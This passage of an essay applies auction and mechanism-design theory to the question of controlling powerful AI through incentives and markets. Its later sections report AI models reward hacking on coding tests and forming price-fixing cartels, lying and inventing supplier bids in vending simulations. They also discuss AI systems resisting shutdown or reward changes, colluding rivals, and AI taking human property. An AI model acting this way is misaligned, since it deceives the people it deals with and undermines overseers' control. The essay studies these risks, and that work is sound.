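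Nisan and Ronen also propose letting bidders help the algorithm openly. Each bidder submits an honest bid and an appeal, which suggests other inputs to try. Bidder 2 could bid £8 and ask the auctioneer to test a bid of £11. The auctioneer would compare the two allocations using the original bids and choose the one worth £16. If bidder 3 valued B at only £1, the auctioneer would reject the suggestion. A bidder who knows of a profitable lie can submit it as an appeal instead. This gives bidders a good reason to be honest, but the guarantee is weaker than full truthfulness because an appeal can cover only lies that the bidder has thought of.

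### Auctions for bidders who want one bundle

Changing the payments can also restore the incentive to bid honestly. In *Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions*, Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham study bidders who each want one particular bundle. Their auction charges each winner the lowest bid that would still have won, and losers pay nothing.

If the auctioneer in the example serves the highest bid first but uses these payments, bidder 1 wins and pays £8. Bidder 2 could still win A by bidding £11, but she would pay £10 for an item worth £8 to her. In general, a winner's price does not depend on her own bid, so bidding too high can only add wins that cost more than they are worth, and bidding too low can only lose profitable ones. The argument works for any allocation rule in which offering more money, or asking for fewer items, never turns a winning bid into a losing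 one.

The ranking described earlier, by value divided by the square root of the number of items, satisfies this condition. Lehmann and colleagues can therefore make it truthful for bidders who want one bundle, and it still guarantees 1/√m of the best welfare, which is close to the limit for any fast algorithm. They cite a real example of such bidding, a sale of timber rights in New Zealand in which most bidders wanted all the sites in one area.

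The method fails once a bidder wants either of two bundles. Suppose Red bids £10 for A, and Green wants either B alone or both items. An auctioneer who ranks bids by price per item will give Green the pair if she bids more than £20 for it, and otherwise only B. Green will bid honestly only if the prices she faces don't depend on her own bids.

- If Green values the pair at just over £20 and B at just under £10, she will get the pair. For honesty to pay, the pair must cost at most about £10 more than B.
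- If she values the pair at just under £20 and B at almost nothing, she will get only B. For honesty to pay, the pair must cost at least about £20 more than B.

No prices satisfy both conditions, so no payment rule can make this auction truthful.

### The cost of truthfulness in harder auctions

Theorists have proved several limits on truthful mechanisms for bidders with more complicated values. The table compares these limits with what fast algorithms can guarantee when everyone is honest. Here n is the number of bidders and m is the number of items or projects. Values are submodular, meaning that an extra item adds less value the more a bidder already has.

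| Problem | Guarantee with honest bidders | Limit with truthfulness | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction, no randomness | 63% | About 1/√m | NP ≠ RP |
| Auction, randomness allowed | 63% | 1/n^γ for some fixed γ above 0 | Small circuits can't solve NP-hard problems |
| Choosing exactly k public projects, no randomness | 63% | About 1/√m | None in the version that counts messages |

The limits for auctions come from *The Computational Complexity of Truthfulness in Combinatorial Auctions* (Dobzinski and Vondrák, 2012). RP is a class of problems that randomized algorithms can solve quickly. Both assumptions are somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP. With 10,000 items, the limit in the first row is about 1%.

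The proof for auctions without randomness uses the fact that a truthful auction in effect offers each bidder a price list that does not depend on her own bid, and must give her the bundle she likes best at those prices. Dobzinski and Vondrák show that an auction with a good approximation guarantee must sometimes offer a bidder an exponentially long list. They then construct a bidder whose favourite bundle on that list encodes the solution to a satisfiability problem, so the auctioneer would have to solve an NP-hard problem to keep the auction truthful.

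This bidder would also struggle to choose from the list herself. If bidders can work out their best bundle at given prices, randomized truthful auctions can do much better. Assadi, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2022), in *Separating the Communication Complexity of Truthful and Nontruthful Algorithms for Combinatorial Auctions*, cite one whose guarantee falls only as 1/(log log m)³.

When communication is the only limit, the proven welfare loss from requiring truthfulness is tiny. For two bidders with XOS values, the class described earlier in which a bundle has several possible uses, Assadi and colleagues show that a truthful auction without randomness can't guarantee more than about 74.6% of the best welfare using a practical number of messages, while an algorithm can guarantee 75% if the bidders are honest. The real loss could be much larger, since the best known truthful auctions without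 randomness guarantee only a fraction of about √(log m/m) of the best welfare, where m is the number of items.

Truthfulness is harder to achieve when an auction takes several rounds, because bidders can react to what others reveal. A bidder may prefer to lie if an honest message would provoke a rival into a damaging response. *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited* (Qiu, 2026) studies auctions in which honesty must be each bidder's best strategy even against rivals who behave irrationally or out of spite. Without randomness, no such auction with a practical number of messages can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible welfare when there are many bidders, even if items are gross substitutes. This is surprising because the best allocation is easy to find for gross substitutes, and VCG keeps bidders honest as long as their rivals respond as the rules intend.

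### Truthfulness without a conflict of interest

*On the hardness of being truthful* (Papadimitriou, Schapira and Singer, 2008) proved the first large gap of this kind, for a problem in which a planner chooses public projects that everybody shares. According to *A Truthful Randomized Mechanism for Combinatorial Public Projects via Convex Optimization* (Dughmi, 2011), the limit of about 1/√m applies to mechanisms without randomness that must choose exactly k projects.

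A participant can gain by lying even when everyone shares the same goal. Suppose a planner and a regional council both want two new clinics to serve as many of the region's six villages as possible. Site X would serve villages 2 to 5, site Y villages 1 to 3, and site Z villages 4 to 6. The planner first picks the site that serves the most villages, then the one that adds the most. That gives X and either Y or Z, which together serve five villages. If the council falsely reports that X would serve nobody, the planner will choose Y and Z, which serve all six.

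*Limits on Computationally Efficient VCG-Based Mechanisms for Combinatorial Auctions and Public Projects* (Buchfuhrer, 2011) proves that for a similar problem with only one participant, no fast, deterministic, truthful mechanism can guarantee much more than 1/√m, unless small circuits can solve NP-hard problems. Buchfuhrer points out that the definition of truthfulness is lopsided, because the mechanism has to run quickly but must also rule out lies that would take its participants longer than the age of the universe to find. In a large region, the council might have to solve an NP-hard problem to know which lie to tell.

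Buchfuhrer reduces this imbalance by letting the mechanism use some of the participants' computing power. The mechanism then performs better on some problems, but others remain just as hard, so the imbalance explains only part of the performance lost by requiring truthfulness.

Dughmi gives a fast randomized mechanism that guarantees 63% of the optimal value if the planner may choose up to k projects instead of exactly k. It works for a large class of submodular values that includes the clinic example, but participants must be able to report how much they value random selections of projects. Honesty is each participant's best strategy on average over the mechanism's random choices. If P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm could guarantee more, even with honest participants.

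### Losses that faster computers can't remove

Ensuring that people report truthfully can lead to a worse solution even with unlimited computing power. In 1999, Noam Nisan and Amir Ronen studied a planner who assigns jobs to machines and wants the last job to finish as early as possible. Only a machine's owner knows how long that machine would take to do each job, and the planner pays owners for their work.

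VCG minimizes the total time worked, so it gives each job to the machine that can do it fastest. Suppose there are ten machines and ten jobs. One machine needs 59 minutes for any job, and the others need 60. VCG gives all ten jobs to the fastest machine, which finishes after 590 minutes. Giving each machine one job would finish them all in 60 minutes.

With m machines, the schedule VCG chooses can take up to m times as long as the best one. Nisan and Ronen conjectured that no truthful mechanism without randomness could guarantee a smaller factor. George Christodoulou, Elias Koutsoupias and Annamária Kovács proved this in *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (2023). The theorem does not assume P ≠ NP or limit the planner's computing power.

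Randomness improves the guarantee by a factor of about two. Wang, Xu and Zhang (2026) prove in *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling* that no randomized truthful mechanism for m machines can guarantee an average finishing time below (m + 1)/2 times the shortest possible. An earlier mechanism achieves (m + 5)/2. For ten machines, the best possible guarantee is therefore between 5.5 and 7.5 times the shortest finishing time.

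These results are about finishing times, so they do not show that truthful mechanisms must do badly on welfare. They also depend on owners having separate private information about every job. If each machine has a single private speed and everyone knows the size of each job, a planner with unlimited computing power can find the best schedule while still giving owners an incentive to report their speeds truthfully.

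The theorem by Myerson and Satterthwaite that Ova used against central planning does concern welfare. Suppose a seller values a painting at £40 and a buyer values it at £60, but neither knows the other's value. VCG would charge the buyer £40 and pay the seller £60, so somebody else would have to supply the other £20. If the ranges of possible values overlap, the theorem implies that no voluntary arrangement can guarantee every worthwhile trade without such a subsidy, even if honesty has to be the best strategy only on average.

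If the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anywhere between £0 and £100, the best voluntary arrangement without a subsidy produces a trade only when the buyer's value is at least £25 higher. It achieves about 84% of the possible gains from trade. Finding the best allocation only requires comparing the two values, so the whole loss comes from private information.

### Honesty that pays on average

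Many of the limits on truthful auctions depend on requiring that honesty be each bidder's best strategy whatever the others do. If honesty only has to be best on average, given commonly known probabilities of bidders' values, much of the conflict between truthfulness and approximation disappears. Dughmi, Hartline and colleagues (2017) show in *Bernoulli Factories and Black-Box Reductions in Mechanism Design* how to turn any algorithm for maximizing welfare into a mechanism that is truthful in this weaker sense, with as small a loss of average welfare as the designer wants.

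The mechanism misreports bidders' values on their behalf. For each bidder, it generates possible reports at random, simulates what each would win on average, and submits one that suits her true values well. It charges a price that makes it in her interest to report those values honestly. The running time is polynomial, but it depends on how many kinds of bidder there could be, and that number is enormous if bidders can value a billion bundles in almost any way. The designer must also know how likely each kind is.

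Without that knowledge, according to *The Complexity of Black-Box Mechanism Design with Priors* (2019), no method can turn every algorithm into a mechanism in which honesty is always each participant's best strategy while roughly preserving the algorithm's worst-case guarantee. This is true even when each participant's private information is a single number.

A designer can also accept some dishonesty. Roughgarden's work on simple auctions showed that selling items separately can achieve a good share of the best possible welfare at equilibrium, even though bidders don't report their true values.

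### Whether lying is too hard to compute

A mechanism may not need to make honesty the best strategy if profitable lies are hard enough to find. John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proposed this idea for elections in 1989. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite had proved in the 1970s that every non-random voting rule that can elect any of three or more candidates sometimes rewards a dishonest ballot, unless one voter decides everything. Bartholdi and his colleagues found a rule under which the winner is easy to compute, but it is NP-hard for a voter to work out whether a dishonest ballot would help. The rule compares candidates in pairs and breaks ties in favour of those who beat stronger opponents. However, they also showed that a simple algorithm quickly finds a useful lie under several common rules.

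NP-hardness does little to prevent strategic voting in small elections. Five candidates can be ranked in only 120 ways, and a voter who knew how everyone else would vote could test them all. Ten candidates can be ranked in about 3.6 million ways, which a computer can still test quickly. Not knowing the other votes is usually a bigger obstacle than the calculation.

Larger elections are often easy to manipulate too. In 2010, Toby Walsh tested the single transferable vote, which eliminates the weakest candidate in each round and is NP-hard to manipulate. He used randomly generated votes and votes from real elections. In almost every case, a computer could quickly find a way for one voter to change the result or prove that none existed.

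Theory also gives a reason to doubt this kind of protection. Ehud Friedgut, Gil Kalai and Noam Nisan proved in 2008 that random lies work fairly often in elections with three candidates and random votes. Under any rule that treats the candidates equally and isn't close to a dictatorship, some voter's chance of gaining from a random change to their ballot shrinks no faster than about 1/n, where n is the number of voters. Later work extended the result to more candidates, where the chance is smaller but still shrinks only polynomially. So no such rule can be hard to manipulate in all but a negligible share of random elections, though real votes aren't random.

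Nisan and Ronen object to auctions that rely on profitable lies being hard for bidders to find. A bidder needs only a lie that earns her more than honesty, not the most profitable one. She may also be able to test lies on a copy of the auctioneer's software if the rules are public.

This protection weakens as participants get better at computing, whether through faster solvers or AI agents that bid for them. The auctioneer can also use better solvers, which under VCG payments reduces how much a bidder can gain by lying. But a bidder can spend months studying one auction, while the auctioneer may have 20 minutes to allocate everything. A truthful mechanism doesn't depend on who computes better, because it makes all lies unprofitable, including those nobody yet knows how to find, although this guarantee may reduce welfare.

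## What this implies for controlling powerful AI through incentives

People with different goals can be useful to one another without caring much about each other. A baker sells good bread because she wants the money, competition stops her from charging too much, and property law stops her customers from taking the bread without paying. Some economists and AI researchers hope that pay, contracts, competition and property law could also make powerful AI systems useful to people whose goals they don't share. Developers can't yet give a system exactly the goals they intend, so a method that worked whatever its goals would be very valuable.

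### Trading with robots under a shared law

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Prefer Law to Values* that people should care more about sharing a law with robots than about sharing values with them. Someone who had to move abroad would look for a country where people wanted her skills, sold things she liked at low prices and left her property alone. She would care much less about how they answered surveys about their values. Hanson thinks that if robots, too, get what they want mainly by trading, it hardly matters what they want.

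Hanson compares people in a world of vastly more capable robots to retirees choosing a country. People would have few skills to sell, but they could live comfortably on the income from their property. He thinks this could last if robots used the same law to keep the peace with people as among themselves.

*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to Hanson, argues that shared values would be worth far more than trade. A person gains a lot from trading with the world economy, but she would gain much more if its highest goal were to please her. One commenter on Hanson's post asked why engineers who could make robots value obedience to the law would not give them other good values too.

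If AI systems don't value the law for its own sake, somebody has to enforce it. Suppose people own property worth £100 million to an AI system. Trading with them would earn it £20 million, and a failed attempt to take the property would cost it £50 million. If the system cares only about its average gain, it will prefer to trade as long as its chance of success is below about 47%. If that chance rises to 90%, the penalty for failure has to be at least £700 million to deter it, and if success is certain, no penalty for failure can deter it.

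Laws that robots need for dealing with one another might also protect people, because robots would have a reason not to weaken them. But robots could exclude people from that protection. Colonial settlers often respected one another's property while taking land from people their courts did not protect.

### Economies of AI agents

Several recent proposals involve designing markets for AI agents. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets, partly separated from the human economy, in which agents trade with one another. In one version, every user starts with the same amount of a virtual currency, which their agents use to bid for computing time, data and tools. The aim is that no user would prefer someone else's purchases and leftover currency to their own, a test of fairness from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin.

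Equal budgets may not produce equal results. Tomašev and colleagues point out that more capable agents may bid more skilfully, and cite a preliminary study in which more capable AI assistants negotiated better deals for their users.

In a second paper, *Distributional AGI Safety*, much of the same Google DeepMind team (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that human-level general AI may first appear as a network of narrower agents that hire one another. The researchers propose paying agents for following safety rules and charging them for harm to others. For example, an agent that filled a shared database with repetitive text would pay a fee, because the clutter makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone else. An agent taking on a risky job would put down a deposit and lose it if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently.

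They think such a network may be easier to govern than a single powerful system, because overseers can watch transactions more easily than they can interpret a system's internal reasoning. But market rules are only one of four layers of defence in their proposal. The others are monitoring, regulation, and safety standards that require each agent to be aligned individually. The layers also have to fail for different reasons. If each layer fails 10% of the time, all four fail together 0.01% of the time when the failures are independent, but 10% of the time when the same weakness defeats all of them.

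Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect better bargaining to be the main benefit of AI agents. Agents that search, negotiate and write contracts at low cost could remove many of the transaction costs that Coase thought prevented efficient deals. They could also make better market designs practical. Some matching systems require each job seeker to rank thousands of jobs, which no person would do by hand but an agent could do from a written description of what she wants.

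Easier transactions can also cause new problems, such as more job applications than employers can read. Shahidi and colleagues leave open whether people would be better off overall. They also explicitly set aside superintelligence, so their argument, which is about giving people better tools for dealing with one another, doesn't show that a market could restrain a system far more capable than everyone in it. In Hadfield and Koh's *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), the outcome likewise depends on which mechanisms and institutions people build.

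*Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) proposes having parts of a single AI system compete for resources, which would expose conflicts between them. This competition takes computing power, so the paper uses Coase's theory of the firm to argue against dividing the system into too many parts.

### A market in arguments

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed using incentives to get honest answers from a model that knows more than its users. His method, which he describes in *AI safety via market making*, trains two models:

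1. The first model predicts what a person will think about a question after hearing the arguments.
2. The second model writes an argument that will move the person's opinion as far as possible from the prediction.
3. The first model takes this argument into account and predicts again.
4. The two models repeat this until the prediction stops changing.

Users then keep the first model and discard the second. Hubinger compares the second model to a trader who can influence what she bets on. If a share that pays £1 when a claim turns out to be true costs 50p, a trader who buys it and then raises the claim's probability to 80% makes an average profit of 60%. If the price is stable even though traders can do this, it should already reflect everything they could do to move it. Likewise, a stable prediction should already reflect every argument that would change the person's mind.

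The person's final opinion can still be wrong, because a false argument may be more convincing than any true one. Hubinger hopes to expose most lies by letting a later version of the second model question the version that made an earlier argument. The method also requires both models to care only about the current step. If the second model planned ahead, it could reveal information bit by bit to earn more reward. Developers therefore need some control over what the models care about before the incentives can work. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) applies the idea to groups of language models and relies on the same kind of short-sightedness to prevent long-term scheming.

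### Why contracts and rewards are incomplete

A perfect contract would specify what a worker earns for every action in every possible situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, point out that real contracts never do this, because nobody can think of every situation, writing more clauses costs money, and courts can't verify everything that matters.

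The reward function that developers use to train an AI system has gaps for much the same reasons. OpenAI once rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to go round in circles hitting targets and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard such gaps as "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

Stronger incentives can make the problem worse. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that paying for work that is easy to measure can draw effort away from work that isn't. Suppose the value of a teacher's week equals the hours she spends preparing pupils for tests times the hours she spends on creative problem-solving. If she splits ten hours equally, the value is 25. If the school pays her only for test results, she may spend all ten hours on tests, which makes the value zero. A fixed salary can therefore work better than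 a bonus for test results.

A fixed salary works because teachers have other reasons to teach well. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a worker who earns a set amount for each box she carries across a room. If there is a vase in her way, she walks around it, although her contract doesn't mention vases. She knows she might have to pay for the vase, lose her job or feel ashamed. A robot that is rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will need a way to consult the laws and norms that fill the gaps in human contracts.

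They also consider systems that could resist shutdown or changes to their reward. Correcting such a system's goal would be like renegotiating a contract with someone who can refuse. The developers might have to compensate it for giving up its original reward, and a system that expected this could try to strengthen its bargaining position first.

### Why a stronger optimiser is harder to control

The case against relying on incentives starts from these gaps. An optimiser is a system that searches for actions that score highly on some goal. The argument is as follows:

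1. Incentive schemes pay for something people can measure, which is never exactly what they want.
2. Some actions therefore earn high pay while doing harm.
3. With human participants, this is usually tolerable because most people never find the worst of these actions, and rivals or officials of similar ability catch many of those who do.
4. A much stronger optimiser finds more of these actions and is harder to catch.
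5. So a scheme that works well for people may fail for a much stronger optimiser.

Protection can depend heavily on participants' limited ability to search for loopholes. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is a loophole that earns a higher reward than any honest plan, and a participant examines plans at random.

| Plans examined | Chance of finding a loophole |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
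| 100,000 | 99.995% |

The same contract is nearly safe with the first participant and almost certain to fail with the last. If the designer removes 99% of the loopholes, a participant who examines 100 times as many plans has the same chance of finding one as before. Real loopholes aren't scattered at random, and some contracts may have none, but a designer who has tested a contract only on weaker participants can't easily tell whether it has any.

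Penalties similarly depend on the overseer's ability to detect cheating. Suppose an agent gains £10,000 if it cheats undetected and loses its deposit if it is caught. With a 50% chance of detection, a £10,000 deposit reduces the average profit from cheating to zero. If the chance of detection falls to 1%, the deposit has to be £990,000, which an honest agent might not be able to afford.

The designer's task may also be harder than the optimiser's. If pay and harm are easy to calculate for any given plan, whether a contract has a loophole is a question in NP, because a loophole is easy to check once someone finds it. A designer who wants to be sure there are none has to prove that the answer is "no", and some questions in NP may have no short proof of a "no".

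### AI systems that exploited a score or a market

Recent tests show that AI systems exploit such gaps. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) gave coding models hard problems they had not seen. Nearly every model tried to obtain an answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest problems. The paper suggests that the models had learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked answers, and kept trying it in a test that didn't leak them. The researchers couldn't test OpenAI's GPT models or Alibaba's Qwen models.

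More capable models don't always cheat more. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of tasks and exploited none, while GPT-4o completed 79.5% and exploited 0.9%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest exploit rate, 13.9%, compared with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, a related model that had not had the same reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such tests, treats the DeepSeek comparison as a sign that training matters and warns against inferring an effect of model size from different models' rates.

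Model size may still matter in some cases. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that cheating appeared only above a certain size in one training environment, and that safety behaviour could partly suppress it. In the 21 games of *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 won often and cheated little, but a model's behaviour in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another.

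These results count against the simplest version of the argument, because a system that can find a loophole may not use it. They are weaker evidence that incentives can control such a system. When a model ignores a loophole that would have raised its score, something other than the score is restraining it, most likely its training. In that case, its developers have already made some progress in shaping its goals, which incentives were supposed to make unnecessary.

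A second example comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests models by having them run simulated businesses. In its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of one set of simulations, compared with 4 for Claude Opus 4.8. It also lied to a supplier about a rival offer in one vending-machine run. This behavior has not increased with every new model. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* had reported that Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than its predecessors and had dropped their other deceptive tactics.

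In July 2026, three models ran competing vending machines for a simulated year. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), they began to coordinate prices once they knew they would compete for the same customers in San Francisco. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon undercut it. The Japanese site TechFeed gives final balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Claude Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3.

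TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke agreements with rival agents, invented supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. The test scored models only on their final bank balance, so it rewarded profit and didn't penalize dishonesty. These were simulations, and a real business that behaved this way would face lawsuits and lose customers. But the models behaved badly in ways that a profit motive alone would predict.

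### Hard problems, easy checks and rival systems

Defenders of incentives can reply that computational hardness limits AI systems too. If P ≠ NP, no AI system can efficiently solve every large NP-hard problem, so none can always find the most profitable loophole. This is a good answer to anyone who assumes that a superintelligent system could work out anything. But, like the dishonest bidders in the previous section, the system needs only one loophole that is more profitable than honesty. It could also be far faster than people without solving any NP-hard problem efficiently. If it were a million times faster, it could do in one second what takes a person more than 11 days.

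Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A person who could never prove a theorem can still pay for a proof that a computer has checked. Similarly, the solvers that grid operators use show how close a plan is to the best one. If people pay only for work they can check in this way, the worker's greater ability threatens them much less.

This covers only work that can be reliably checked. A program can pass its tests and still be wrong on inputs they don't cover, which is why models can cheat on coding tasks. The consequences of economic policy advice may take decades to appear, and people may then disagree about whether they were good.

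Rival AI systems could do some of the checking. A commenter on Hanson's post argued that societies restrained powerful people by making them compete, and that AI systems might restrain one another if there were many of them. Suppose ten rivals each have a 20% chance of noticing when another system cheats, and earn a reward for reporting it. If their chances are independent, at least one will notice 89% of the time. If all ten are copies of one model and share its blind spots, the figure could be as low as 20%.

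The rivals must also prefer reporting to joining in. Earlier sections described pricing programs that learned to keep prices high together, and Tomašev and colleagues want their markets monitored for the same behaviour. The vending contest gives some reason for hope, because GPT-5.6 Sol soon undercut the minimum price it had suggested. That helps customers, but it also suggests that an AI system's promises may be unreliable. A balance between rivals is also less useful to people if all the rivals would gain from taking human property.

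### What complexity classes show about alignment proposals

Hubinger has also used complexity theory to estimate how far a weak judge could supervise a strong model. In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), he treats the human judge as a polynomial-time algorithm that can consult a model with unlimited computing power. A proposal reaches a complexity class if the judge has a strategy that makes the best-scoring model answer every problem in that class correctly, even if the judge can't check the answers.

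| Proposal | How it works | Class it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | A model copies a person | P |
| Debate | Two models argue in front of a person | PSPACE |
| Amplification | A model copies a person who can consult the model | PSPACE, later raised to EXP |
| Market making | A model predicts a person's final opinion | EXP |
| Debate with cross-examination | Debaters can also question earlier versions of each other | NEXP |
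| Market making with pointers | Arguments can refer to stored text of any length | R |

PSPACE contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes. EXP contains those an algorithm can solve in exponential time, and NEXP contains those whose yes-answers it can check in exponential time. R contains every yes-or-no problem that an algorithm can solve at all. These results are lower bounds, so a proposal might reach a larger class.

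A weak judge can get correct answers to questions she couldn't answer alone. Suppose the judge can add only two numbers at a time and wants the total of 3, 5, 2 and 7. She accepts an argument only if it adds two numbers from the list or two of the first model's predictions. The first model predicts 8 for the first pair, 9 for the second and 17 for the whole list. If it had predicted 20 for the whole list, the second model could have changed her opinion by pointing out that 8 + 9 = 17. If it had predicted 10 for the first pair, the second model could have done the same with 3 + 5 = 8. The predictions are stable only when all of them are correct, and the same method works for a list of any length.

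The method depends on the model being right about every smaller question. Adding up 1,000 numbers takes 999 additions. If the model got each one right 99% of the time, independently, and nobody corrected the errors, the whole chain would be right only about 0.004% of the time. For problems in the larger classes, the number of smaller questions can grow exponentially.

One commenter on Hubinger's post argued that this undermines the safety case for such proposals. If nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P, and PSPACE is larger than P, then nobody can build a model that plays optimally in these schemes. The existing safety arguments are about optimal play, so they don't show that the models people can build will be safe.

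Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought this took the complexity classes too literally. If people could solve every problem in P and machines could solve nothing outside it, no machine could solve a problem that people can't. He pointed out that he can solve a satisfiability problem with fewer than ten clauses, even though satisfiability is NP-complete. He can't multiply a trillion numbers, even though that problem is in P. Shah regards the results as analogies that show how a scheme might help a person get answers beyond her own ability. He expects real models to fall short of optimal play, but still finds it useful to know what optimal play would lead to.

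Hubinger also described his proofs as something like analogies. He agreed that arguments about optimal play may not apply to real models, but didn't think this was necessarily bad news, because researchers could look for guarantees that don't depend on optimal play. The First Welfare Theorem has the same limitation, since it doesn't show that trading will reach clearing prices. Hubinger's results are a reason to study some proposals before others, but they aren't evidence that a model trained under one of those proposals will tell the truth.

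### How much of the danger follows from P versus NP

If P ≠ NP, no incentive scheme that runs in a feasible amount of time can guarantee the best allocation in every case. This was already true of economies made up entirely of people, which have survived a great deal of inefficiency. The claim that incentives would fail dangerously needs further premises:

- The AI system has goals that conflict with people's interests, and its training doesn't stop it from acting on them.
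- Some of the actions that serve those goals are catastrophic for people, and not merely wasteful.
- The system can find such an action and carry it out before people or rival systems stop it.

None of these premises follows from P ≠ NP. They could all be true if P = NP, and a practical algorithm for NP-hard problems would make loopholes easier to find. They could also all be false even though the allocation problem is NP-hard. For example, a market that achieved only 60% of the highest possible welfare could be safe, as long as nobody in it could profit from a catastrophe.

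An efficient market could still be very bad for people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that even ideal markets give little weight to those who start with little. In the Fisher markets described earlier, the equilibrium maximizes a sum that weights each buyer by her budget. If AI systems held 99% of all budgets, people would have a combined weight of 1%, even if the market cleared perfectly and everyone obeyed the law. Hanson's retirees could still live well on 1% of a vastly richer economy, but only if they kept their share and the price of food and land did not rise faster than their income.
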